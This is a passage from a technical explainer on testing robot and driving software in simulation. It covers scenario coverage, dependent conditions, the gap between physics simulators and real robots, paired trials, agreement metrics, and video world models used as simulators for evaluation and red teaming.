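flights to reach all 32, whereas working through the grid in order takes 32. But even full coverage is weak evidence when the grid is coarse. This one has nothing between normal lighting and total darkness, and one safe flight does not clear a situation that contains endless variations. A finer grid quickly becomes unmanageable, since twenty two-valued conditions already give more than a million situations. For continuous variables, Corso and colleagues describe an alternative called dispersion, which is the radius of the largest ball in the space of scenarios that contains no tested point.

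Proma and colleagues call the possible situations limitless, so the tester has to choose which ones to test. In *Targeting the Right Situations*, Proma (2026) tried choosing them with fuzzy logic, which turns expert rules such as "dark and narrow is dangerous" into a risk score from 0 to 1. She planted five faults in a drone's flight software and tested each one ten times in situations that scored above 0.7 and ten times in random situations. The high-risk situations exposed the faults in 48 of 50 runs, and the random situations exposed them in 12 of 50.

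The difference is large, but five faults is a small sample, and she reports no runs of the unmodified software in the same situations. In the earlier study, the drone crashed in the dark without any planted fault, so some of the 48 detections may be due to the conditions rather than the planted faults. The filter also rules out discoveries in places the experts consider safe. For example, the high-risk tests will not reveal that a floodlight blinds the camera in a wide tunnel.

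### Where the probabilities come from

A coverage grid gives common and rare situations the same weight. To find the most likely failure or estimate the probability of failure, the tester also needs the probabilities in the disturbance model. Logs can supply these for common conditions, but they contain few rare events. A farm's records might show how often the track is wet, and Fremont and colleagues suggest learning the distance between cars from data.

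Expert judgement fills the gap, sometimes with little evidence to support it. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examines a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light, which can injure people within 3 m. It assumes that a person who knows the risk enters the outer, middle and inner zones around the robot with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. For a curious person unaware of the danger, all three are 1. Before accounting for the robot's sensors, the chance of reaching the inner zone is therefore 7.5% for the informed person and 100% for the curious one. The study also found that a high-performance detector cut the risk about a hundredfold compared with having no detector. That comparison is more useful to a designer than the injury probabilities, which depend heavily on the assumed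 probabilities of entry.

The third source is a behaviour model, which learns from recordings how people walk or drive and predicts what they will do next. Its probabilities, written $p(x \mid s)$, depend on the current state of the scene, so a simulated walker can hesitate when the robot comes close. However, the recordings show mostly ordinary behaviour and include few people tripping or panicking. If they predate the robot, they also don't show how people behave around it.

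### Conditions that occur together

Even if the probability of each condition is right, combining them as if they were independent can give the wrong failure rate. The earlier calculation for the farm track treated reaction delay and ground as independent and gave 65 failures in 10,000 runs. But rain both makes the ground slippery and makes the camera work less well, so reaction delay and ground are linked.

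Suppose the slow detections now cluster on bad ground. Of the 10,000 runs, 1,500 are still on wet ground and 500 on mud. The medium delay occurs in 5% of runs on dry ground, 20% on wet ground and 40% on mud, and the long delay occurs in 0.25%, 2% and 10% respectively. These figures are invented, but they leave the total number of runs with each delay unchanged.

| Failing scenario | Failures if independent | Failures if rain affects both |
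|---|---|---|
| Medium delay on mud | 45 | 200 |
| Long delay on wet ground | 15 | 30 |
| Long delay on mud | 5 | 50 |
| Total in 10,000 runs | 65 | 280 |

Assuming independence understates the failures by a factor of more than four, and the worst collision by a factor of ten. Even with the better tyres from the earlier example, 80 failures would remain, more than the independent model predicted with the old tyres. An engineer who checked the delays against one set of logs and the ground against another would miss this error, because each variable has the correct distribution on its own.

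To account for dependence between conditions, the simulation can draw the weather first, then the ground and the delay given that weather. This requires logs that record them together. Felske and colleagues note that the robot's own work can also link conditions, since cultivating raises dust and changes the soil. Their scheme lets a condition change when the machine passes. For example, crop height drops from 70 cm to 20 cm at the cutter bar. Dependence can also make the robot safer than a model with independent conditions predicts, for instance if walkers stay at home when it rains.

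### What the description leaves out

A search can only find failures that the description can express. The track example assumes that the person stands still. With a delay of 0.5 s on wet ground, the robot then stops half a metre short of them. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, they meet after about 1.1 seconds, while the robot is still moving. More runs with different delays and braking would not reveal this collision, and an estimate of the failure probability would also leave it out.

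One option is to let a generator propose things that nobody listed. Language models can do this in words, and video world models, which predict what the robot's cameras would see, can do it in pictures. But the simulator can use only what the scenario format can describe. In the experiment by Hodge and colleagues, the language model could have proposed a spilled drink or a running child, but the files it wrote could specify only a starting point, obstacles and tiles. To add the drink, somebody would have to model how wheels slip on it.

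Another reply is statistical. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats recorded scenarios as random draws, as in the coupon collector's problem. After enough draws, we can be confident of having seen every kind of scenario above a certain frequency. For example, a kind that makes up one in 1,000 scenarios has only a 5% chance of being absent from 3,000 independent recordings, since $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. This limits how common an unseen kind can be, as long as conditions don't change. Three thousand recordings from a dry summer provide little evidence about November, and even if conditions stay the same, they will probably miss a kind that occurs once in a million scenarios.

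Finally, engineers can update the description after deployment. When a robot has a near miss, they add the missing variable and search again. They could also look for recordings that match none of their scenario programs, which would reveal some gaps before anything goes wrong. Otherwise, they find a gap only after it leads to a near miss or an injury, and only if the robot recorded what happened. If its camera never detected the child behind the trailer, the log may show an uneventful drive.

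## Checking a physics simulator against the real robot

A simulator takes a description of a scenario and calculates what happens in it. Most robot testing uses a *physics simulator*, which computes motion from equations for mass, force and friction. The tester should compare the simulator with the real robot before searching for failures.

### How a physics simulator works

The simulator treats the robot and most objects as rigid bodies, which have a mass and a shape that never bends. Joints connect the bodies and limit how they move relative to each other. Time advances in small steps of length $\Delta t$. At each step, the program adds up the forces $F$ on a body of mass $m$ and updates its velocity $v$ and position $x$. A common rule is

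$$v_{k+1} = v_k + \frac{F}{m}\,\Delta t, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + v_{k+1}\,\Delta t.$$

The computed stopping distance depends slightly on the step length. A farm robot that brakes from 2 m/s at 2 m/s² needs exactly 1 m to stop. With steps of 0.01 s, the rule gives 0.99 m. With steps of 0.1 s, it gives 0.90 m, which is 10 cm too short and makes the robot look safer than it is.

When two bodies touch, the simulator pushes them apart with a force $N$ perpendicular to the surface. It also resists sliding with a friction force of at most $\mu N$, where the coefficient $\mu$ depends on the two materials. On level ground, a robot can therefore brake at no more than $\mu g$, where $g$ is 9.8 m/s². The dry ground in the track example corresponds to $\mu = 0.41$ and the mud to $\mu = 0.10$.

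To simulate the sensors, the program renders an image from the camera's position and traces each laser beam to the first surface it hits. People and vehicles follow a script or a learned behaviour model. Gazebo, a simulator that many robotics researchers use, works this way.

### Where the gap comes from

A single friction coefficient describes soft ground poorly. Wheels sink into mud, push it ahead of them and leave ruts that affect the next pass. If the simulator assumes braking of 2 m/s² on wet ground but the real robot manages only 1.3 m/s², the medium delay on wet ground becomes a failure, and the failure probability on the track rises from 65 to 200 in 10,000.

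Simulators can also get contact between hard objects wrong. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes false contacts, with the contact direction reversed, on a simulated rack with walls less than 5 mm thick. It also compares eight robot policies' results in simulation and on a real robot. False contacts were rare in the successful runs and did not explain the gap between simulation and reality.

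Plants, cables and packaging bend, so simulating them as rigid bodies is inaccurate. An object's weight and friction are also often unknown, according to World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026). Tomato plants grow and every harvest changes them, so engineers can hardly repeat a real test under the same conditions, which makes the simulator hard to check against reality. This is partly why WUR (2026), a Dutch agricultural university, is building a simulated greenhouse.

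Simulated images tend to be too clean, without glare, dust or a dirty lens. But a visible difference from real images may not change the software's behaviour, so the tester has to check whether it does.

Timing errors are easier to overlook. Many simulators can pause the simulated world while the software computes, but a real robot keeps moving. If the real computer takes 0.06 s longer than the simulated one, the scenario with a short delay on mud goes from passing by 10 cm to failing by 2 cm. That scenario makes up 450 of every 10,000 runs, so the failure probability rises from 65 to 515 in 10,000. These extra failures are mild, since the robot still stops 48 cm short of the person, but an estimate that ignored the lag would be too low by a factor of about eight.

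Human reactions are probably the hardest part to model. *Challenging Human-Aware Robot Navigation with an Intelligent Human Simulation System* notes that tests in simulation have been limited to simple scenarios for lack of simulated people who behave rationally. It proposes a better simulated person, but says experiments with real people are still mandatory for a mature system.

### Different results from the same input

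A simulator may also give different results when the same test is repeated. *Testing a non-deterministic robot in simulation* examines a farm weeding robot that can pass or fail in the same world with the same mission. One cause is that the robot's programs run in parallel, so messages between them arrive in a slightly different order each time. A scenario that fails in three runs out of ten will usually pass a single run, so the tester should run each scenario several times and record the share of failures.

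Test results can also depend on the choice of simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and cites several in which the same driver-assistance software behaved differently in different simulators. Agreement between two simulators is some reassurance, but both may leave out the same real-world feature, such as ruts.

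### Component tests and paired trials

The check begins by testing one component at a time. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) took commands recorded from a real robot arm and the path its gripper followed. They sent the same commands to a simulated arm and adjusted the stiffness and damping of its joints until the two paths matched. The commands were fixed in advance, so errors in the simulated camera could not affect the result.

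For the farm robot, a tester could brake from 2 m/s on each kind of ground and measure the stopping distance. Separately, the tester could place a dummy in front of the camera at different times of day and measure the reaction delay. But the whole robot may still fail even if both components pass their tests. For example, hard braking can tip the robot forward and point its camera at the ground, so it loses sight of the person.

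A *paired trial* catches such interactions by running the same situation once in simulation and once on the real robot. Conditions never match perfectly, so the tester should record what happened in the real trial, such as when the dummy started to move, and then rerun the simulation with those values. If the results still differ, tests that combine real and virtual parts can help to find the cause. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) tested a small vehicle in pure simulation, in two such combinations, and fully in the real world. If a failure disappears when the real vehicle replaces the simulated one in the same virtual surroundings, the simulated vehicle is the likely cause.

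### False alarms and missed failures

In an early comparison of this kind, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used a self-driving car and a simulated copy of a test track in California. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. The 1,294 simulated versions varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A version counted as a failure if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian, which happened in about 2% of them.

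They then chose seven versions to run with a real car and a dummy on a motorised platform. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but lay close to failing ones, and two had passed comfortably. The table shows the outcomes of the 23 track runs.

| | Failed on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 5 (confirmed failures) | 3 (false alarms) |
| Safe in simulation | 1 (missed failure) | 14 (confirmed safe) |

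*Precision* and *recall* summarise such a table. Precision is the share of predicted failures that also happen on the real robot, here 5 out of 8, or 63%. Recall is the share of the real robot's failures that the simulator predicted, here 5 out of 6, or 83%.

The recall depends heavily on which versions the testers chose. If the same rates held for all 1,294 versions, about 16 of the roughly 26 predicted failures would be real, and the simulator would miss about 85 others, giving a recall of 16%. The true recall is probably much higher, because the missed failure came from a version close to failing, and such versions accounted for 10 of the 15 runs in the bottom row. The comfortably safe versions had no failures on the track, but they ran only five times. Even if those runs were independent, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45%.

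A false alarm wastes engineers' time and may lead them to make the robot more cautious than necessary. A missed failure is worse because it leaves a dangerous robot in service with a good test record. It is also harder to observe. Testers can try each predicted failure on the real robot, but missed failures are scattered among thousands of runs that looked safe in simulation. If one safe-looking scenario in 1,000 really fails, a tester again needs about 3,000 random trials to be fairly sure of seeing one. The track tests took about eight people a full day for roughly 25 runs, so 3,000 would take them about 120 days.

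With a smaller budget, it makes sense to divide the trials among predicted failures, scenarios with a small safety margin, and randomly chosen scenarios that look safe. The random ones will rarely fail, but they are the only check on parts of the simulator that nobody suspects.

The car's movements also varied a lot. In five track runs of one version, its closest distance to the pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. In another version, the simulated car stayed at least 5.85 m from the pedestrian, while the real one came within 1.94 m. Fremont and colleagues also reran four track tests in simulation, five times each, using the recorded timings. They compared paths by their worst deviation, counting a metre and a second equally. Real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11, while repeated simulations differed from each other by 1 to 4. They suggest several causes, including a slight slope that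 the simulator modelled imprecisely, sparser simulated laser readings and a different computer.

### Which faults show up in simulation

Paired trials compare single runs, but a tester can also check whether simulation reveals the same underlying faults as field work, even if no two runs match. In 2017, Sotiropoulos and colleagues took 33 bugs from the history of the navigation code for Mana, an experimental rough-terrain robot, and examined what it would take to reproduce each one. *The virtual lands of Oz* (Robert, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2020) reports that only one bug needed an accurate simulator, because it involved mechanical vibration.

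The result was encouraging for simple simulators, but it covers only bugs that developers had already traced to the code. A failure such as skidding on mud might never appear in such a list. Bugs that engineers can reproduce once they know about them may also be hard to find beforehand.

In a follow-up study, Robert and colleagues tested Oz, a commercial weeding robot that drives between rows of vegetables at 0.4 m/s. Its maker thought the simulator was too unrealistic for more than a quick check before field tests. The researchers ran 400 simulated missions in randomly generated fields, and 192 failed. They then compared the faults behind these failures with the maker's notes from five field sessions.

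| Fault | Found in the field | Found in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable U-turns | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong guess when the robot loses sight of the row | Yes | Yes |
| Poor alignment at the start of a row | Yes | Yes, after an added check |
| Double vision of the stakes that mark row ends | Yes | No |
| Skidding | Yes | No |
| U-turns that need more space than allowed | No | Yes |
| Excess speed downhill | No | False alarm |
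| Late stop after an error | No | False alarm |

The simulator missed skidding because its wheels did not grip and slip realistically, and it missed the double vision because its images were too crisp. The late stops came from a fault in the simulator's scripts, and an engineer who trusted them could have spent weeks looking for a braking problem that the robot didn't have. Simulation did find the U-turn fault that caused most of the failures in the field. The 48% failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in real fields, since the virtual ground was rougher.

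*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), a study of the inspection robot ANYmal, gives weaker evidence on this point because it reports no paired trials. Of the eight engineers surveyed, half were not concerned about the gap between simulation and reality, and half were marginally concerned. One had seen only failures that the search tool had already produced. However, field tests of the company's released software revealed two new types of failure, and the engineers then requested simulated tests to reproduce them. They also worried about missing sensor noise, moving objects and obstacles that were too simple.

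Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, directly measured how well failures found in simulation carry over to the real robot. They tested a small wheeled robot that steers by feeding camera images to a neural network. They searched in Gazebo for patches of image noise that made it fail, then tried a selection on the real robot. Precision was 95%, but recall was only 67%, so simulation missed a third of the real failures. Precision may be high here because a tester can add the same noise to a real image as to a simulated one, whereas a physical condition such as mud can't be reproduced that exactly.

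*RoboBuilder* (2026) concentrates on missed failures, where a design passes in simulation but fails in reality. AI agents designed robots in simulation, and people built all 135 designs that passed and gave each up to three tries on a real course. A design that failed every try was a missed failure. For failures on the first two levels of difficulty, an agent compared film of the real robot with the simulation at matching times and judged whether the design, the simulator or the construction was at fault. If the agent changed the simulator, the change counted only if the design then failed in simulation as it had on film. This rule is sensible, but a simulator adjusted to reproduce one failure may become less accurate elsewhere, so it needs fresh trials.

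*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reviews robot programs written by AI coding agents and finds that researchers rarely measure whether programs that pass in simulation also work on the real robot. In one study that did, 8 of the 10 tasks solved in simulation also succeeded on the real robot.

### Measuring agreement across policies

Developers also use simulators to choose between policies, which requires only that the better policy scores higher. Two measures of agreement are common. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$, $S_i$ its simulated rate, and $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ the averages over $N$ policies. The *Pearson correlation* is

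$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2 \, \sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}}.$$

It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one. Li and colleagues point out that it penalises a simulator whose ranking is right but whose scores don't follow a straight line. It can also swing widely when the policies are about equally good. They therefore proposed a second measure, the *mean maximum rank violation*:

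$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} \; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}\{\text{the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\}.$$

The score weights each ranking mistake by the difference in real-robot performance between the two policies, so swapping two similar policies raises it only slightly. Zero is the best score. The table shows an example with three policies.

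| Policy | Real success rate | Predicted rate | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The simulator correctly ranks A first but swaps B and C, whose real rates differ by 0.1. The mean maximum rank violation is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.067, and the Pearson correlation is about 0.65.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) applied both measures to five policies that turn images and instructions into arm movements. It compared three simulators with a real arm on nine tabletop tasks, using 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The best simulator, REALM, averaged a correlation of 0.79 and a rank violation of 0.03. SIMPLER, which Li and colleagues built, averaged 0.40 and 0.13. When the testers changed the lighting or blurred the image, the policy that did best on the real arm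 came first in SIMPLER, second in REALM and fourth in VLA-Arena, the other simulator.

Some of this disagreement may be noise. Each policy had only about 45 real runs per type of change, which leaves a standard error of around 7 percentage points on a success rate near one half. *H2RBench* (2026) found rankings of four methods too unstable to score task by task, so it pooled its tasks. Pooling gives steadier numbers, but it can overrate a simulator that correctly predicts only which tasks are easy.

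In REALM, simulated and real results agreed more closely after the policies received some extra training on simulator data. This may help a developer compare designs, but it is less useful for a safety check because the retrained policy is not the one that will be deployed.

Both measures can also be perfect when the predicted rates are badly wrong. If the simulator in the example had predicted 0.2 for policy C, the correlation would be 1 and the rank violation 0, although every prediction would be 30 percentage points too low. The *mean bias error*, which *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) reports for a simulator of surgical robots, measures this error as the average simulated rate minus the average real rate, which would be −0.3 here.

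The more dangerous error is for a simulator to understate failure rates, and both measures can miss it. Suppose three robots fail in 2%, 4% and 5% of real runs, and the simulator predicts 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.5%. It scores perfectly on both measures, although its predicted failure rates are ten times too low. When failures are rare, the rank violation also stays small however bad the ranking is. If the simulator put these three robots in reverse order, the score would still be only 0.027, better than the average for REALM. A tester who needs the failure rate itself has to compare the simulator's predictions with real outcomes, and can use the same paired trials to correct them statistically.

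## Using video-generating models as simulators

A *video world model* is a neural network that has learned from recorded video how scenes change. It predicts what the robot's cameras would see after each action. It can start from a photograph, whereas a physics simulator needs a 3D model of every object in the scene, along with its mass and friction. The video model contains no equations for force or friction, so if it predicts that a cup will stay upright when the gripper nudges it, it does so because cups usually stayed upright in the training videos.

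### How a policy runs inside a video

The policy works as it would on the real robot, except that generated frames replace the camera images:

1. The tester supplies a first image from each camera and an instruction, such as "close the laptop".
2. The policy takes the images and the instruction and chooses its next movements.
3. The world model takes the same images and the chosen movements, and generates the next frames for every camera.
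4. The policy takes the newest frames and chooses again, and the loop continues until the time is up.
5. A person or a vision-language model watches the video and judges whether the run failed.

In symbols, the policy $\pi$ chooses an action $a_t = \pi(\hat o_t)$ from the current images $\hat o_t$, and the world model draws the next images from a probability distribution:

$$\hat o_{t+1} \sim p(o_{t+1} \mid \hat o_t, a_t).$$

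Many video-generating models start from random noise and clean it up step by step until it looks like video, so the same scene can end differently each time. Each scene therefore needs repeated runs, as in a non-deterministic physics simulator.

Each generated frame becomes the input for the next, so small errors build up over a run. A physics simulator also records positions and contact forces, and a program can compute the safety margin from them. A generated video contains only pixels, so the program first has to estimate distances from the images, and it has no contact forces to use.

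### Changing a scene with a sentence

Video models appeal to people testing robots in open environments because new hazards take little work to add. Putting a child behind a trailer on the farm track in a physics simulator requires a model of the child, their clothes and their way of walking. With a video model, the tester can add the child to a photograph by describing them in an image editor, then use the edited photograph as the first frame.

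Google DeepMind built a system of this kind for robot arms and tested it in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). An image editor changes the view from the overhead camera, for example by adding a pink brush to the table. A version of the video model Veo 2 then fills in what the other three cameras would see. Another version, with extra training on robot recordings, generates the video of the robot's run. It produces all four views as tiles of one picture, which helps keep them consistent.

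Carmakers edit recorded drives in the same way. *X-World* (2026) describes a model that the Chinese company XPeng uses to test its driving software. XPeng's engineers took a recording of a car driving straight ahead and inserted a cyclist darting out from behind a parked car. Older simulators that reconstruct a recorded street in 3D fail when the software steers far from the recorded path, because no camera recorded the street from there. A generative model fills in plausible versions of the missing views.

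An edited scene can show that a robot fails when a child appears behind a trailer, which is enough for falsification, but testers still have to estimate how often such scenes occur. Editing the first image also controls only the start of the run, and the model determines whether the child then steps out.

### How well the Veo system predicted success

DeepMind's team compared the system with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. They tested eight versions of one policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, they varied the object positions and backgrounds, and reworded, misspelt or translated the instructions. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people judged from the video whether it had succeeded.

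In these familiar scenes, the system ranked the eight policies accurately. Its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones but rose with them.

The team then changed the scenes in four ways, adding a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle, and rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the Pearson correlation between predicted and real success across the four kinds of change was 0.86, and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.06. The system correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce the policy's success most and soft toys least. The predicted rates were again too low.

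The correlation is based on only four points, and four unrelated pairs of numbers would give one at least this far from zero about 14% of the time. A single pair ranked in the wrong order would produce a rank violation of 0.06 if its real success rates differed by 12 percentage points. The comparison of policies is probably stronger evidence, although it was less clear for unfamiliar objects, because all the policies did badly with them.

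The videos also showed why the strongest policy failed. When told to put the pink brush in a bowl, it often reached for a more familiar object, such as a banana. An engineer can act on that observation even if the predicted success rate is wrong.

### Red teaming by scene editing

The same study used edited scenes to look for unsafe behaviour. The team generated pairs of an image and a request, and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to discard unsuitable ones. In each remaining pair, the hazard had to be apparent only from the image and request together. Each pair also needed either an ambiguous request, such as one that didn't specify which of two bottles to pick up, or a person within the robot's reach. The team left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without running the policy.

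The paper describes two failures in detail. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot moved its gripper to the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid with a pair of scissors still on the keyboard. The real robot behaved in the same unsafe way when the team staged both scenes with props.

This is good evidence that the system can find real hazards before anyone is near the robot. But the team staged scenes in which the video had already shown a failure, so the check gives some information about precision but none about recall, which depends on how many hazards the system missed. For example, a gripper that stops just short of a hand in the video might hit it in reality, but nobody would have a reason to stage that scene.

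To measure how often dangerous scenes look safe in simulation, the tester would have to stage a random sample of the safe-looking scenes with a dummy hand and cheap laptops. If 60 such scenes passed without harm, the tester could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 20 of the safe-looking scenes were dangerous. That is a weak guarantee for a household robot, which might meet dozens of such scenes a day.

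### Successes that never happened

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video world models against recordings of real robots and human hands. The researchers gave each model the first image and the exact movements that followed, then compared the generated video with the real one. No policy ran, so any difference between the videos came from the video model. The benchmark has 335 episodes of picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers, and most last about two minutes. In the episodes that people performed or controlled remotely, about 40% of the individual attempts failed.

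In one example, the real gripper closes without catching the fruit, but the generated video shows a successful grasp. In another, the robot's arm moves in the video almost as it did in reality, but the drawer stays open, whereas the real drawer closed.

All the models' scores show the same gap between the arm and the objects it handles. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for placing the arm correctly and 45.4 for the objects, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. The gap makes sense because the input specifies where the arm goes, but the model has to predict what happens to the fruit.

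The table shows how the models declined over time on one robot, the AgiBot G2. The outcome score measures whether the objects ended up in the right state after each attempt. The overall score averages this with scores for position and appearance.

| Model | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, whole episode | Overall, first 30 s | Overall, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
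| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 35.0 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 49.6 | 30.4 |

GE-Sim 2.0 had an advantage because it had already trained on an earlier AgiBot robot. On a different make of robot, its overall lead in the first 30 seconds fell from 19.9 points to 6.8.

The outcome score is the percentage of statements about the visible objects that the model gets right, including objects the robot never touched, so a score of 60 does not mean that the model got 60% of the attempts right. If three fruits are on the table and the model is wrong only about the one the robot tried to pick up, it still scores 67. The model is therefore likely to be less accurate about dropped or spilled objects than its score would imply.

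The decline over time is a problem for safety tests because many failures develop slowly. A tester can limit the decline by starting many short runs from real photographs taken at different points in a long task. But short runs would not reveal a failure that builds up over minutes, such as a stack of plates that leans a little more with each plate.

### Which way the error goes

In the Veo study, the model predicted too few successes, while in *WorldOracle* the model showed a success when the robot had actually missed the fruit. Predicting a false success is more dangerous in a safety test than predicting a false failure, because it hides a real failure instead of raising a false alarm.

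Duan and colleagues measured agreement, so their scores don't reveal how often the models erred towards success. Other studies find that tendency. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model that shows a robot cleanly lifting a milk carton, although the instruction specified that the lift fails. Its explanation is that the model had seen mostly successful manipulation in training. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the predictions of the baseline model followed the line

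$$\text{predicted success} = 0.919 \times \text{actual success} + 0.087,$$

so a policy that always fails would appear to succeed in about 9% of its runs, while the prediction for a nearly perfect policy would be about right. The actual rates here came from a physics simulator, so the comparison with real robots is indirect.

Glitches may explain why the Veo system erred the other way. Its videos sometimes contained them, especially when the gripper touched small objects, and in one run a new object appeared from nowhere. A glitch can make a run fail when it would otherwise have succeeded, but the paper doesn't establish that this explains the low success rates.

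A video model that overestimates the overall failure rate can still miss real failures. Suppose a model simulates 10,000 runs on the farm track, 65 of which would fail in reality. It shows a third of these failures as safe stops and 1% of the safe runs as failures. The simulation would then contain about 142 failures, more than twice the true number, but miss about 22 real ones. A tester would have to compare individual runs, as in a paired trial, to find the missed failures, because the success rates alone would suggest that the model is too cautious.

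A video model that understates how often the robot succeeds can hide hazards that arise only after success. If the gripper wrongly fails to pick up a knife in the video, the tester will never see the robot carry the knife past someone's face. The low success rates in the Veo study therefore don't show that its safety tests were cautious.

When a video wrongly shows a success, the error has a larger effect if the policy chooses its next actions from that video. A real robot that misses the fruit may try again and knock over a glass. If the video shows the fruit in the gripper, the policy moves on to the basket and never makes the second attempt. Tests that replay recorded movements, as *WorldOracle* does, can detect the false grasp but can't show how it changes the policy's later choices.

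### Training on failures

The training videos contain mostly successes, so *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) added failures. It compared predictions with real results for six policies, each in the same 90 situations. The correlation was 0.983 and the rank violation 0.002, the closest agreement in any of these studies. However, the test replayed the movements that each policy had made on the real robot, and a tester with a new policy doesn't have those recordings. GPT-5 judged the generated videos, so the result also depends on the judge, not only on the video model.

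*DreamTrue* trained its model on what would have happened if the robot had moved differently. This reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and almost removed the tendency to overestimate them.

Adding more failures to the training data doesn't always help. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), adding recent failures of the policy reduced the model's optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but it made successful and failing actions alike look worse, so the model was no better at telling them apart. The paper's method, CureWM, separated them more clearly than labelling every altered action as a failure did. The paper's hardware evidence covers only two objects on one robot, and it did not test whether the method ranks policies correctly.

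The judge can also miss failures that the video shows. In *WorldGym*, Yang replaces the human judges with a vision-language model, which makes it possible to score thousands of runs. Suppose the video preserves 80% of the real failures and the judge notices 90% of those. The tester then sees only 72% of the real failures. A tester should measure the two losses separately, since a better judge can't recover a failure that the video never showed.

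### What to check before relying on the video

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that a world model needs its own validation before its results can count as evidence about a policy. They propose five levels of evidence, each of which builds on the one before:

- **Level 0:** the video looks realistic and stays coherent.
- **Level 1:** different actions lead to suitably different videos.
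- **Level 2:** the developers state the conditions and length of run for which the predictions hold, and the system refuses to make predictions outside them.
- **Level 3:** when a run fails, the tester can tell whether the policy or the simulator caused it.
- **Level 4:** within the stated conditions, simulated results match measured real ones.

When the first levels were applied to two driving models, Vista and Epona, the model with the better-looking video followed the driving commands less well. *GigaWorld-1*, a study of robot arms, likewise found that consistency over long runs and accurate control matter more than short-term realism. A convincing video is therefore poor evidence that the predicted outcome is right, and a tester who watches only a few clips could easily choose the wrong model.

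The level 2 requirement is particularly relevant when searching for failures. A world model learns from the actions in its training data. If careful drivers recorded the farm robot's videos, the footage will include few emergency stops on mud. The model then has little basis for predicting where such a stop would end, but it will still produce a smooth video. A search for failures leads to these unusual situations, so it will tend to use the model where its predictions are least reliable.

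One partial safeguard is to end a run when the model becomes uncertain about its predictions, as *SC3-Eval* (2026) does. A tester should record such a run as unknown, not as safe, since uncertainty is likely to be highest when something unusual happens. This safeguard doesn't help when the model's predictions are wrong but its uncertainty is low, and Oefinger and colleagues note that nobody has a reliable general method for detecting inputs unlike the training data.

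The Veo study compares predictions with real trials, which is the kind of evidence that level 4 requires. But its statistics cover whether the robot completed its task, and it has only examples for harm.

### The Waymo World Model

The best-known commercial system of this kind is the Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) introduced in February. It is based on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates scenes a user can move through. According to NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, the model produces 24 frames per second and keeps a scene consistent for minutes. Waymo trained it further to also generate readings from the lidar on Waymo's cars, a laser scanner that measures distances.

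Engineers can control the model by changing the car's driving, by rearranging the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, or by describing a change in words, such as fog or nightfall. Changing the car's driving lets them see, for example, whether it could safely have gone ahead when it gave way. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's cameras and lidar would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a truck facing the wrong way and a flooded street.

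The full model takes a lot of computation to run, so Waymo uses a more efficient version for long scenes. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which large models create detailed worlds, and smaller models learn from the large ones and run most of the simulations. Developers need to compare each version with reality separately, because a small model can lose details that the large one gets right.

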